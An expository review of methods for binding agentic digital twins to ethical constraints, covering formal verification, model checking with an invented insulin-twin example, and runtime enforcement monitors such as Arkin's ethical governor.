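# Formal procedures for holding deployed agentic digital twins to ethical standards

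## What an agentic digital twin is and what binding it to ethical standards means

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular real system, kept up to date with data from that system. This target system can be an aircraft engine, a factory, a city or a human heart. According to the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), the term emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA, where it meant a detailed simulation that would mirror the life of an individual flying vehicle. Much of the early work tracked the condition of airframes and engines. Researchers have since proposed or built twins of farms, ice sheets, hospitals and patients.

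An agentic digital twin also chooses and carries out actions on its target system with limited supervision, such as changing a machine's settings, retiming a traffic signal or delivering a drug. Holding such a twin to ethical standards while it runs is an unsettled problem, partly of engineering and partly of law, and the proposed solutions differ a good deal in what they can guarantee.

### Models, shadows and twins

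The usual classification of these systems, from *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018), depends on which data flows between the machine and its model are automatic. With a digital model, people carry the data both ways. For example, an engineer measures the machine, types in the numbers, and later adjusts the machine by hand. With a digital shadow, sensor data reach the model automatically, but a person has to carry any data back. In a digital twin, strictly defined, both flows are automatic. Kritzinger and colleagues found little literature on twins in this strict sense in 2018, and more on models and shadows.

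Not everyone draws the line there. The National Academies also treat two-way interaction as central, but they let the return flow pass through people, so a tumour model that feeds into an oncologist's treatment plan counts as a twin. An international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2023), is looser still. Its definition, which nima's *What is a digital twin?* reproduces, calls for data connections that let the physical and digital states converge "at an appropriate rate of synchronisation", and puts no figure on "appropriate". In practice people apply the label even to dashboards and isolated simulations, as San, Rasheed and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems*, complain. The broad usage does little harm so long as one asks, separately, what the twin does to its target system. (It also has an unrelated second meaning, an AI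 stand-in that answers or decides in a person's place.)

### What changes when the twin acts

San and colleagues rank twins on a scale from 0 to 5. A standalone twin (0) is a design drawing or simulation with no live data. Twins at the next four levels describe the present state (1), diagnose faults (2), predict (3), and prescribe (4), which means ranking possible actions and leaving the choice to someone else. A level 5 twin takes the action itself. Weather forecasting models are among the most sophisticated twins built, but they reach only level 3 because they predict the weather without acting on it. The medical example at level 5 is closed-loop insulin delivery, in which a device automatically regulates a patient's glucose, but most healthcare twins still only describe or diagnose.

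San and colleagues use "agentic" for a twin that forms goals and plans its own actions. A factory controller that adjusts a valve all day by following a policy an engineer fixed in advance acts automatically, but they would class it as reactive. *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes agentic systems as setting sub-goals, choosing tools and taking several steps towards an objective with limited supervision.

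In rough outline, the loop starts when a person states a goal. The agent breaks it into subgoals, runs models and solvers to compare plans, and sends the selected action to the physical system through the existing controllers. The system's new state then updates the twin, and the agent revises its plan. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review that describes this loop, also records a disagreement among engineers about whether the agent is part of the twin or a separate system that uses it. The distinction could matter a lot to an auditor, because if the agent is separate, a certificate for "the twin" may cover the forecasting model and miss the agent that makes the decisions.

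The most obvious change is that when a twin can act, its wrong forecast can become a patient's dose instead of a number on a screen that a doctor can disregard. The patient's later readings then partly reflect the effects of the twin's own actions. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people or systems act on it.

A less obvious change is the loss of ordinary human judgement at the moment of action. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a robot that helps people dress. A human carer asks permission first and closes the curtains without written instructions, but a machine that takes over the task does these things only if its designers build them in.

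### Three dimensions of agentic twins

Burr and colleagues classify twins along three dimensions, with three levels on each.

The first dimension is where agency is located. It is external when a consultant queries a twin of a patient's heart to help choose between surgery and drugs, because the twin decides nothing. It is internal when a factory twin resets machine parameters on its own to raise output. Agency can also be distributed, as in a city where traffic software, several urban twins and the physical roads respond to one another so closely that no single component decides where the traffic goes.

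Coupling, the second dimension, is how closely the parts depend on each other. A navigation app is loosely coupled to traffic because it receives updates at intervals and the driver can ignore it. A factory twin that exchanges data continuously with an AI controller is tightly coupled. At the third level, constitutive coupling, twin and target form a new system, and a change in one alters what the other is. An example is a factory twin that turns workers into "productivity units" and reorganises the factory around that measure. This risks lock-in, where the system looks optimal by metrics it created. Burr and colleagues see early traces of constitutive coupling in Singapore's variable road tolls, but a sceptic could reasonably call those tolls ordinary feedback control. It is not obvious how an inspector would tell this third level from very tight coupling.

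The last dimension is how far the model can change itself. A static model keeps its structure and rules, like a navigation app with a fixed routing algorithm. An adaptive model adjusts its parameters within fixed categories, as when a factory twin refines its process models from sensor data. A reconstructive model can create new categories. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory twin begins by sorting materials by composition and ends up sorting them by a scheme of its own. This dimension probably matters most to anyone writing rules, because reconstruction could eliminate the terms a rule is written in, while adaptation changes the numbers it refers to.

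Three levels on three dimensions give 27 combinations. Burr and colleagues name nine and regard three as existing or emerging now:

- the Tool, with external agency, loose coupling and a static model;
- the Adaptive Monitor, with external agency, tight coupling and an adaptive model;
- Active Steering, with internal agency, tight coupling and an adaptive model.

Of these, only Active Steering acts by itself. Three more configurations lie at what they call the threshold. One of them, the Governor, combines internal agency with constitutive coupling, and they think current technology could already produce it. They consider the remaining three mostly theoretical and suggest treating one as science fiction. This is conceptual work illustrated with examples, so the sorting into present and future rests on the judgement of four informed people, not on a count of deployed systems.

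### An invented example

Suppose that a person with diabetes has an agentic digital twin. It reads a glucose sensor, forecasts the patient's glucose, sets an insulin pump and sends data to a clinic. The patient, the twin and its rules are inventions, though closed-loop insulin delivery is real. In the terms above the twin has internal agency and tight coupling, and if its forecasting model keeps adjusting to the patient, it is a case of Active Steering. It has three ethical constraints:

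- E1: the twin does not increase the insulin dose if it forecasts glucose below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre).
- E2: the twin sends no data without valid consent.
- E3: if the patient refuses a dose, the twin withholds it, and it alerts a clinician if it forecasts danger.

An ethical constraint here is an ethical standard restated as a checkable condition on the twin's actions. Much of the difficulty lies in restating the standard this way.

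### From principle to constraint

The principle of respect for a person's autonomy is far too general for a machine to check. Townsend and colleagues distinguish such principles from rules, which give guidance for a particular context, and from the actions that follow the rules. To get from a principle to a rule, they look for a proxy, something actionable that can represent the principle. Their proxy for autonomy is consent. For the glucose twin, this yields the norm that it must not pass on a patient's data unless the patient has agreed.

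The machine must still be able to read the information a norm depends on. Townsend and colleagues point out that a rule about facial expressions is useless for a robot that cannot recognise them, and that a rule may require engineers to add a capability. E2 needs a consent record. Its designers might decide that consent is valid if the record names this clinic, covers this kind of data, and shows no expiry or withdrawal. The twin then checks these conditions before each transmission and sends nothing if any of them fails.

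Townsend and colleagues concede that a set of rules about privacy need not capture everything that respect for privacy involves, and the same is true of rules about consent. The twin can check that a consent record exists, but not whether the patient understood the form or felt free to refuse. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) notes that people renew consent over days or weeks, while an agent's decision cycle takes fractions of a second. Someone therefore has to choose how old a consent may be before the twin must ask again.

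The translation can also go badly wrong. Calinescu and colleagues examine a home-care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, but must not call if the person does not assent. The exception is meant to respect the person's autonomy, but it also stops the robot from calling for help when the person is unconscious and cannot assent. Automated analysis of the rules can expose this flaw, and the repair is to apply the prohibition only when the person is responsive. The robot then needs new hardware or software to check for responsiveness, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and looking for a reaction.

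The robot's rule is a SLEEC rule, a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural rule made of a default duty and ordered exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for a robot that coaches diabetes patients, in which the last exception whose condition holds takes priority. E3 fits this form easily. Its default duty is to withhold a dose the patient refuses, and its exception is that if the twin forecasts danger, it must withhold the dose and alert a clinician.

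When a patient refuses medicine and may come to harm as a result, E3 also puts autonomy ahead of preventing harm, two principles that Townsend and colleagues decline to rank in advance. The refusal always stops the pump, and the concern about harm triggers only an alert. Other designers might choose differently for a patient whose illness has already clouded their judgement. Even if everyone accepts this choice, E3 has two gaps. It does not yet define "danger" numerically, so no machine can check for it. It can also conflict with E2, because sending an alert transmits data. If a patient has withdrawn consent, refuses a dose and is heading for danger, E3 requires an alert that E2 forbids.

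### Checking, enforcing, arguing, certifying

Once a constraint exists, people can use it in several ways, which differ in when they apply and what they produce. These uses are often conflated under words like "compliance".

| Method | When it acts | What it yields | Applied to E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Before deployment, and again after a redesign | A proof about a model of the system, or a counterexample | Proof that the modelled controller never raises the dose while the forecast is below 70 |
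| Runtime monitoring | During operation | A report of each violation | An alarm when the twin orders a forbidden increase |
| Runtime enforcement | During operation | A blocked, changed or added action | The forbidden increase never reaches the pump |
| Assurance | Throughout design and use | An argument with evidence, open to challenge | Grounds for trusting the forecast and the block on the pump |
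| Legal conformity | Before sale or use, and for as long as legal duties last | A legal status, with duties and liability | A basis for putting the device into lawful use |

Formal verification means proving mathematically, or checking exhaustively, that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. The National Academies use "verification" differently, to mean checking whether the code correctly solves the equations of the twin's mathematical model. They reserve "validation" for checking whether that model represents the real world well enough for its intended use. A twin can pass both kinds of verification and still fail validation. For example, E1 constrains what the twin does about its own forecast, so if the model's fidelity is poor, meaning its state and predictions match the patient badly, the twin can obey E1 perfectly while the patient's glucose falls below 70.

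Monitoring and enforcement both observe the running system, but enforcement, as De Sanctis and colleagues describe it, also intervenes to correct deviations. A component called the enforcer does this, and it is separate from the agent that makes the decisions. The difference between monitoring and enforcement is serious for an insulin pump, because an alarm may sound after the pump has delivered the dose.

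Following a technical standard is also not the same as complying with the law. ISO/IEC publish the vocabulary for digital twins but do not certify conformity with their standards, a service that independent bodies offer. Statutes apply whether or not a system is certified. Calinescu and colleagues treat the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation as mandatory for their care robot because its makers intend it for use in the EU.

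### Five approaches

Proposals for binding a deployed twin fall into five groups, and a careful operator could combine them.

- Proof before deployment: engineers show by formal verification that the twin's design obeys its constraints, and do not switch it on until they have.
- Enforcement during operation: an enforcer checks the twin's actions as they arise and blocks, changes or supplements those that would break a constraint.
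- Limits on authority: the operator gives the twin only narrow powers, for example through execution permits, which are revocable authorisations for one kind of action, valid only while stated conditions hold.
- Audited assurance arguments: the developer sets out an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the twin meets a stated goal in a stated setting, and outsiders examine it.
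- Decisions reserved for people: some choices, such as whether to override a patient's refusal, never pass to the twin at all.

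## Proving that a twin obeys its rules before it is deployed

Suppose the makers of the glucose twin run it through ten thousand simulated days, and it never increases the insulin dose on a low forecast. This is good evidence about how it will behave on similar days, but weaker evidence about a day when two sensor readings arrive in the wrong order just as the patient withdraws consent, because the makers may not have simulated such a day.

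The main argument for proof is that it covers every behaviour of the model being verified, including rare accidents of timing that tests can miss because they only sample behaviours. Huang, Topcu and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions* that a twin's sensors, network, model and actuators all run at once, and that each can work correctly on its own while the combination fails. For example, two messages from the target system may arrive out of order, and someone has to decide what the twin does with the stale one.

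*The Composition of Digital Twins for Systems-of-Systems* (2025), a literature review, found that simulation-based testing and linked simulations were the most common ways to check a twin. Formal methods gave stronger guarantees but were often hard to apply to complex systems.

### How model checking works

Most of the work below uses model checking, in which a program searches exhaustively through everything a model can do.

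A state is the value of every variable in the model at one instant, and a transition is a permitted change from one state to another. A crude model of the glucose twin might have two variables, the forecast (low or fine) and the order to the pump (hold or increase), and therefore four possible states. E1 forbids the state in which the forecast is low and the order is to increase. If the model can never reach that state, E1 is an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state.

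Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two basic ones are □, "always", and ◇, "eventually". With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", one can write:

- □ ¬(forecast low ∧ order increase), meaning that the twin never orders an increase on a low forecast;
- □ (danger → ◇ alert), meaning that an alert eventually follows whenever there is danger.

The rule about the forecast is a safety property (nothing bad ever happens), and the rule about alerts is a liveness property (something good eventually happens). People verifying a twin usually want both kinds, because a twin that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. For example, a twin that never sends data cannot violate E2. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an alert sent a year late would still satisfy the rule. Timed versions of the logic add clocks so that a rule can include a deadline.

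To check an invariant, the program starts from every permitted initial state and applies every possible transition, then does the same from each new state it reaches until no new states turn up. If it reaches a forbidden state, it returns the path that led there, called a counterexample or trace, which engineers can read step by step to find the fault. If the search ends without a violation, the invariant holds for the whole model. The search can only end if the number of states is finite, so engineers must first reduce continuous quantities such as glucose to a limited set of values.

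### From a twin to a state machine

Huang and colleagues begin with a probabilistic graphical model of the twin, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. In their running example, these quantities include the physical state of the target system, the sensor data, the twin's estimate of that state, and the control commands. They add the communication channel, which earlier diagrams of this kind mostly left out. For every value that crosses a network, they add two nodes, one for the value as received and one for the condition of the channel. Because a drone can only obey a command that reaches it, anything that used to depend on the value sent now depends on the value received.

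Next they convert the diagram into a finite state machine. Each quantity gets a transition that updates it, and the arrows into its node determine what the transition may read. The twin's new estimate, for example, depends on its old estimate, its latest command and the sensor data it has received. Real numbers become integers, and time becomes a series of steps. A channel becomes a queue from which the receiver may take any of the first few waiting messages, so messages can arrive late or out of order.

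In an earlier version of the work, Huang, Varshney and Willcox (2024), in *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with TLA and Information Leakage Control*, give an aggressive manoeuvre a 5% chance of damaging the drone. Their state machine omits probabilities and allows both outcomes, damage and no damage, so the checker can establish whether a bad state is possible but not how likely it is.

They write the machine in the Temporal Logic of Actions, or TLA, a logic from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that describes changes of state as well as states. The whole specification has the form

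Twin = I ∧ N ∧ F

Here, I defines the permitted starting states and N the permitted transitions, exactly one of which happens at each step. Concurrent events are modelled as steps that can occur in different orders. The checker tries every order, so it covers both the case where a new sensor reading arrives before the twin has finished with the last one and the case where it arrives afterwards.

F contains fairness assumptions, which rule out behaviours in which a transition that could happen never does. Under weak fairness, a transition that stays possible must eventually happen. Under strong fairness, a transition that becomes possible again and again must happen again and again, even if it is interrupted in between. Huang and colleagues assume strong fairness for the receipt of messages, so in the model a Bluetooth link that keeps dropping out still delivers its messages eventually. A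 liveness proof that relies on this assumption does not cover a link that fails permanently.

The verification goals come from the same machine. The top-level goal for any twin is

◇ (dist(D, S) ≤ ε)

which means that at some point the distance between the twin's estimate D and the physical state S falls within an accepted error ε. As written this is a weak requirement, because a twin that matched its target once and then drifted away would satisfy it. Nor is synchronisation something to take for granted. *Formal specification and executable analysis of digital twin systems* (2026), which uses a different formal language called Maude, found that discrepancies in the initial state persisted over time.

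Checking this goal directly is often infeasible, partly because nobody can fully observe the physical state. Huang and colleagues therefore break it down into conditions on single transitions. For each transition, the inputs must be valid and come from roughly the same moment, the update must follow its intended logic, and the underlying model must match reality. The checker checks the inputs and the logic. Huang and colleagues mostly assume the match with reality, including that the predictive model is accurate and that the sensors and Bluetooth receivers work.

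### What the drone study found

The target system in the case study is an unmanned aircraft with sensors on its wings. The twin estimates the aircraft's structural health and commands either a conservative or an aggressive manoeuvre. Two of the properties are that old sensor data never overwrite new data and that the twin orders only conservative manoeuvres when estimated health is at or below a threshold. These are engineering requirements, but the rule about manoeuvres has much the same form as E1.

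They ran the model checker, TLC, on a machine with 64 processor cores, and varied one feature of the model at a time.

| Change to the baseline model | Distinct states | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,551,574 | 15 |
| Health starts at 3 instead of 2 | 24,668,110 | 45 |
| Three sensors instead of two | 13,534,045 | 48 |
| Maximum message delay of 3 instead of 2 | 15,307,358 | 39 |
| Sensor noise of up to ±2 instead of ±1 | 15,804,834 | 17 |
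| A command and its physical effect become separate steps | 1,227,202 | 2 |

The baseline model has only three levels of health (0, 1 and 2), and adding one more doubles the number of states and triples the running time. Huang and colleagues argue that many errors show up in small models, so a larger range is worth the extra computation only when it adds a new kind of case. For a rule with one threshold, a few values on either side may be enough.

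Splitting a step into separate ones normally creates more orderings to explore, so the researchers were surprised that the number of states fell by about nine-tenths. They suggest that the checker could merge more states after the split, but this is a hypothesis. The split model might also omit some behaviours of the original, and an engineer would want to rule that out before trusting the faster run.

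Model checking found faults, including a violation of the property that each command the drone executes must be strictly newer than the one before. In the trace, the drone has received no commands yet, so it executes a default manoeuvre with timestamp 1. The twin then sends a command that also has timestamp 1, and the drone executes it, which violates the property because the two timestamps are equal. The drone had accepted the command without checking its timestamp, so the repair was a condition that it accept only commands newer than the last one received.

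The published repair compares a new command with the last command *received*, but the property concerns commands *executed*, and in this trace the drone had executed a manoeuvre without receiving any command. The repair therefore works only if the full specification also records the default manoeuvre as a received command or treats an empty record as a special case. Presumably it does one or the other, but this is the kind of detail that people miss when reading a specification and find by rerunning the checker.

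### Consent withdrawn in transit

The same approach works on E2, the rule that the glucose twin sends no data without valid consent. The following model is invented and as small as possible. It has one message and two variables. Consent is either valid or withdrawn. The data are held by the twin, in transit, received with consent, or received without it. There are three transitions:

- Send: if consent is valid and the twin holds the data, the data go into transit.
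- Withdraw: valid consent becomes withdrawn.
- Arrive: data in transit reach the clinic, and the model records whether consent is valid at that moment.

The invariant is that the clinic never receives data without consent. Of the eight combinations of values, seven are reachable, and one of those seven breaks the invariant. The checker returns this trace:

| Step | Event | Consent | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
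| 0 | Start | valid | held by the twin |
| 1 | The twin checks consent and sends | valid | in transit |
| 2 | The patient withdraws consent | withdrawn | in transit |
| 3 | The message arrives | withdrawn | received without consent |

The twin did nothing wrong at step 1. E2 holds throughout if it covers only the moment of sending, but fails if it also covers the moment of arrival. The English sentence could mean either. Huang and colleagues report the same problem with engineering requirements such as "the most recent control should be used", which nobody can check until they define "recent".

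If the designers want the stricter reading, they can add a check at the receiving end, as in the drone's repair. A gateway in front of the clinic's records reads the consent record when the message arrives. The gateway passes the data on if consent is valid and discards them otherwise. The model again has seven reachable states, but a state with discarded data replaces the one that broke the invariant, so the invariant now holds.

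This repair assumes that the gateway receives every withdrawal instantly and that nothing can happen between its check and the delivery. In practice, the patient probably withdraws consent on a phone, so the withdrawal also has to cross a network. If the model gives the gateway its own copy of the consent record, the fault returns, because the patient can withdraw consent after the twin sends the data, and the data can reach the gateway before the withdrawal does. The designers could instead rule that a withdrawal takes effect when the gateway records it, and have the phone show it as pending until then. This changes the rule to one the system can follow, but someone has to decide whether the patient should accept the delay.

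E2 also needs a liveness property, for example that data eventually arrive if consent stays valid. Otherwise a gateway that discarded all data would pass the check.

The 2024 version of the drone work comes closer to a privacy guarantee. Non-interference, a strict security property, would forbid protected information from affecting what an outsider can observe, which is hard to achieve in a system that exists to exchange data. Huang and colleagues relax it by limiting how useful leaked information could be to someone trying to identify the system. This limit would not replace E2, because a patient can object to even a very small disclosure.

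### A verified twin for heart-failure patients

Ramdani, Montanaro and colleagues (2026), in *HEDA-HF*, apply model checking to the design of a twin that monitors patients with heart failure and alerts a clinician. They model the patient, the sensor, a local device, a cloud service and the physician as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and check the model with a tool called UPPAAL. The patient can be stable, at risk, decompensating (acutely deteriorating) or intervened. The model satisfied all twelve properties they checked. In randomised simulations of the same model, alerts went out within the required 180 seconds about 99% of the time.

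Five of the twelve results establish very little if the checker ran the formulas as printed. One of these properties is meant to ensure that an alert eventually follows if the patient decompensates. Its published formula is A<>(decompensating → alert sent), where A<> means "on every path, at some point". An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the formula is already true at the start if the patient begins in a stable state, and a twin that never sent an alert would pass. The formula should require that an alert follows *whenever* the patient decompensates. The other four properties have the same form. Ramdani and colleagues write a similar requirement correctly elsewhere in the text, so the errors may just be carelessness in the table.

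Another property is that the patient is never both stable and decompensating. This is almost certain to hold, because an automaton is in only one state at a time. The physician in the model is also assumed to respond within a fixed limit, which helps to explain why acknowledgements arrive on time.

Ramdani and colleagues conclude that the twin will not miss a true deterioration, but they acknowledge that they did not verify the medical accuracy of its AI component. If that component classifies a failing heart as healthy, the twin can raise no alert and still satisfy every property.

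### Proofs about ethical choice

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher have spent more than a decade on proofs about agents that weigh ethical concerns. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, they and their colleagues built a language called Ethan for agents that control unmanned aircraft. An Ethan agent is a BDI agent, meaning its program consists of explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. In normal flight it follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If these run out or fail, it requests alternatives from an external planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent has a ranking of these concerns and picks the plan whose violations are least serious.

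When the aircraft is low on fuel, for example, the planner offers three places to land, all of which would break a low-flying rule. Landing in a field with power lines would also put critical infrastructure and objects on the ground at risk. A second field has people in it. The agent chooses the third option, an empty public road, where the only other risk is to critical infrastructure.

The proofs concern a different scenario, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on and the standard right turn does not work. For each of four concerns, Dennis and colleagues proved that if the agent's chosen plan violates that concern, every other untried plan violates something at least as grave. The checker explored every order in which the remaining plans could succeed or fail. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

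The proofs assume that the designers know every context in advance and that the agent is in only one at a time. They also assume that the planner labels its plans correctly, although the prototype used hard-coded stand-ins for a planner. The later journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), suitably qualifies the result by stating that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

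The proof also assumes that the ranking of harms is correct. In a scenario where the brakes fail on a runway, the text of the earlier paper ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the most serious outcome (4) and damage to the agent's own aircraft as the least serious (1). The program listing reverses these numbers. This is probably an error in an abridged listing, but an agent using those numbers would steer towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it obeyed its ranking would still succeed.

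Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a subtler mistake from their own work. They programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology which holds, among other things, that a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. In their example, a fire breaks out at night, and the home can turn on the lights and try to evacuate people, who need light to find their way out. The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1, for the electricity. This made the lights a bad consequence that was the means to a good one, so the principle ruled them out and the home did not evacuate anyone. Each entry looks reasonable on its own, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them all, but the developers could not agree on how to fix the problem.

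They conclude that stakeholder approval is not enough and that verifiers should also prove two kinds of property. The first is that the program follows its ethical theory, and the second is that it does the right thing in particular scenarios, such as always evacuating people in a fire. The smart home passed the first kind of check but failed the second. Scenario checks would also help with the glucose twin. A checker that searched for conflicts between E2 and E3 would find that they clash over alerts after a patient withdraws consent, though people would still have to decide which rule gives way.

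Many dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so there is no scenario property to prove. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) mentions an alternative, an "ethical Turing test" that measures the machine's choice against an ethicist's. This test, too, covers only a sample of cases.

### Code, size and change

Even a perfect proof about a specification does not show that the software matches it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that engineers must still write the code and show separately that it conforms. BDI agents partly avoid this problem. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that their checker, Agent Java PathFinder, examines the program that the agent will actually run, and does so offline, so it does not slow the agent down. The agent's surroundings must still be modelled, though, and it is unclear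 how far a guarantee holds when that model contains errors.

The growth in the number of states is a serious limit, but abstraction can greatly reduce that number when the rules are simple. E1 depends only on whether the forecast is below 70 mg/dL, so a model needs two values for the forecast instead of several hundred. The abstraction has to include everything the real system can do. If one manoeuvre can reduce the drone's health by two points and the model allows for a loss of only one, the proof does not cover that manoeuvre.

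Changes to a twin are harder to handle because a proof applies only to the version checked. The usual response is to repeat the proof after each update. *Formally Verified Self-adaptation of an Incubator Digital Twin* does this for a twin of a small incubator. The system builds a second model of how the incubator will behave after an adaptation, allows for the uncertainty that the adaptation introduces, and checks this model against the safety requirements. Dennis and Fisher similarly suggest that an agent that learns its users' values could re-verify its ethics against standard scenarios and report any conflict.

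Each run of the drone proof takes 15 to 48 hours, so nobody could repeat it every time a twin adjusted a parameter. Repeating it may not be necessary, because the proof still holds if the adjustment stays within the range the abstraction allows. But a twin that invents new categories would need a new specification, and the FM 2026 tutorial *Digital Twins a Briefing for Formalists* (2026) still listed the verification of evolving models as a research opportunity.

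Repeating the proof also does not fix rules that have gone out of date. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) objects that rules fixed at design time assume ethical expectations are stable and foreseeable, when they differ between people and change over time. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses this with an agent that switches rules when its context changes. A model checker verifies that the rules for every context respect key stakeholder values, but this covers only the contexts that the designers anticipated.

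### Learned planners

An agentic twin may well plan with a neural network, which has no list of readable rules to check. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) calls planning and learning inherently challenging to verify, and Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2024 that formally verifying purely learned ethical behaviour might be beyond current capabilities.

One option is to check the network from outside with a contract, which pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. Naeem and Seceleanu (2025), in *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, wrote contracts for a neural-network twin of a wood-fired boiler. One requires that the predicted mass of water not increase when the boiler is above boiling point. They ran the twin on a range of inputs, checked its predictions with UPPAAL, and found prediction errors. UPPAAL checks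 only the simulated runs, so a clean result is closer to passing a good test with a precise pass mark than to a proof about all inputs.

Contracts can also connect a proof about one component to the behaviour of the whole system. Suppose the glucose twin's forecaster guarantees that its error never exceeds 10 mg/dL, even allowing for the effect of the dose being considered. If the dosing component obeys E1, it increases the dose only when the forecast is at least 70 mg/dL, and so only when the true value will be at least 60. This conclusion depends on the forecaster's guarantee, which is an empirical claim about a patient's body that no model checker can prove.

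The more promising approach, at least for narrow rules like E1, is to leave the planner unverified and prove properties of the component that authorises its actions. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that symbolic components, such as BDI agents, make an autonomous system's executive decisions so that engineers can verify them.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) shows that it can be much easier to prove how a robot selects its actions than to prove that those actions keep people safe. In its example, two people walk towards a hole, and a robot can block their way. A separate component simulates each action open to the robot, assesses the predicted harm to the people and the robot, and passes on only the least harmful actions. On a five-by-five grid, Dennis and colleagues could not prove that nobody fell in, because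 the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. One of the two people fell in about 72% of the time, largely because the robot's first move took it to a far corner. They then checked the component alone, with every combination of four possible outcomes for each of four actions. They proved that it selects an action that it predicts will put a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for all the others.

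For E1, the authorising component could be very small. It would block the planner's proposed dose if the dose is an increase and the forecast is below 70. The proof has only four cases to check and holds for any planner, including one that learns every night. It still depends on the forecast being accurate and on the pump accepting commands only from this component. Once the twin is running, such a component is in effect an enforcer.

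## Enforcing ethical rules while the twin runs

People who favour enforcement accept that nobody can prove a learning planner safe once and for all. They rely instead on a small, verified enforcer that checks each command before it reaches the glucose twin's pump. The enforcer responds to events as they happen, so nobody has to foresee them all.

This is a good argument for rules like E1. How far it extends to other ethical standards depends on what the enforcer can observe and control.

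### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an enforcer of this sort for military robots in 2007. In Robohub's interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), he describes the "ethical governor" as a "bolt on component" at the end of an existing control system. The robot could fire only if the governor permitted it. The governor blocked the strike if the target was a civilian or had surrendered, if the robot was outside its assigned zone, or if the strike would damage a church or mosque. It also estimated the damage around a legitimate target and checked that this was within acceptable limits.

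Arkin designed the governor for narrow operations such as clearing a building, and did not try to encode all the laws of war. Arkin also largely kept machine learning out of it, for fear that the robot would start to generalise about whom to target. Each time a strike did more damage than predicted, another component made the robot less likely to fire in similar circumstances, until it would not fire at all. This makes sense for a weapon because holding fire is usually the safe option, but less sense for an insulin pump, because withholding insulin can also harm the patient.

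Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation and did not intend it for deployment. They later adapted it for a robot that assists people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, using rules drawn from occupational therapy guides. The robot steps in when, for example, patient and caregiver start yelling at each other. Arkin said the hard part was recognising when someone was infringing the patient's dignity, which is a perception problem that better rules would not solve.

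### What an enforcer can guarantee

The theory of enforcement comes from computer security. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it if the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor sees one run of the program and cannot see the future, so it can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs.
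- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

The policies that meet these conditions are safety properties ("nothing bad ever happens"). To see why the second condition matters, suppose the twin must explain every dose it withholds. If the monitor treats a withheld dose as a violation because the twin has not yet explained it, it will halt the twin before it can explain. If it lets the twin continue, it might wait forever for the explanation.

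Schneider describes these monitors as automata. One example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows sending. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a state with no transition for sending, and if the program then tries to send, the monitor halts the program. An enforcer for E2 could work in much the same way, except that the automaton would change state when the patient withdraws consent and return to the first state if the patient consents again.

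A monitor can enforce a rule about sending messages only if it sees every attempt to send. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the rule covers only those identified by whoever wrote the rule. The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor's memory.

Halting is a crude remedy because a stopped insulin pump satisfies E1 but can leave a patient whose body makes no insulin seriously ill within hours.

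In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors with more options than earlier ones, including the ability to suppress a program's actions and insert their own. They require a good enforcer to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it does not alter the meaning of runs that already obey the policy.

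Monitors of this type can enforce some policies that a halting monitor cannot. One such policy requires a program that does anything at all to eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions while letting it continue as if they had taken effect. When the program performs the audit, the monitor releases everything at once. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect.

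The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. Under such a property, an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the run so far is valid. In a valid run, the monitor therefore keeps getting chances to release what it has held back. They prove that a monitor can enforce any infinite renewal property, provided that doing nothing is valid and a computer can decide whether a finite run is valid.

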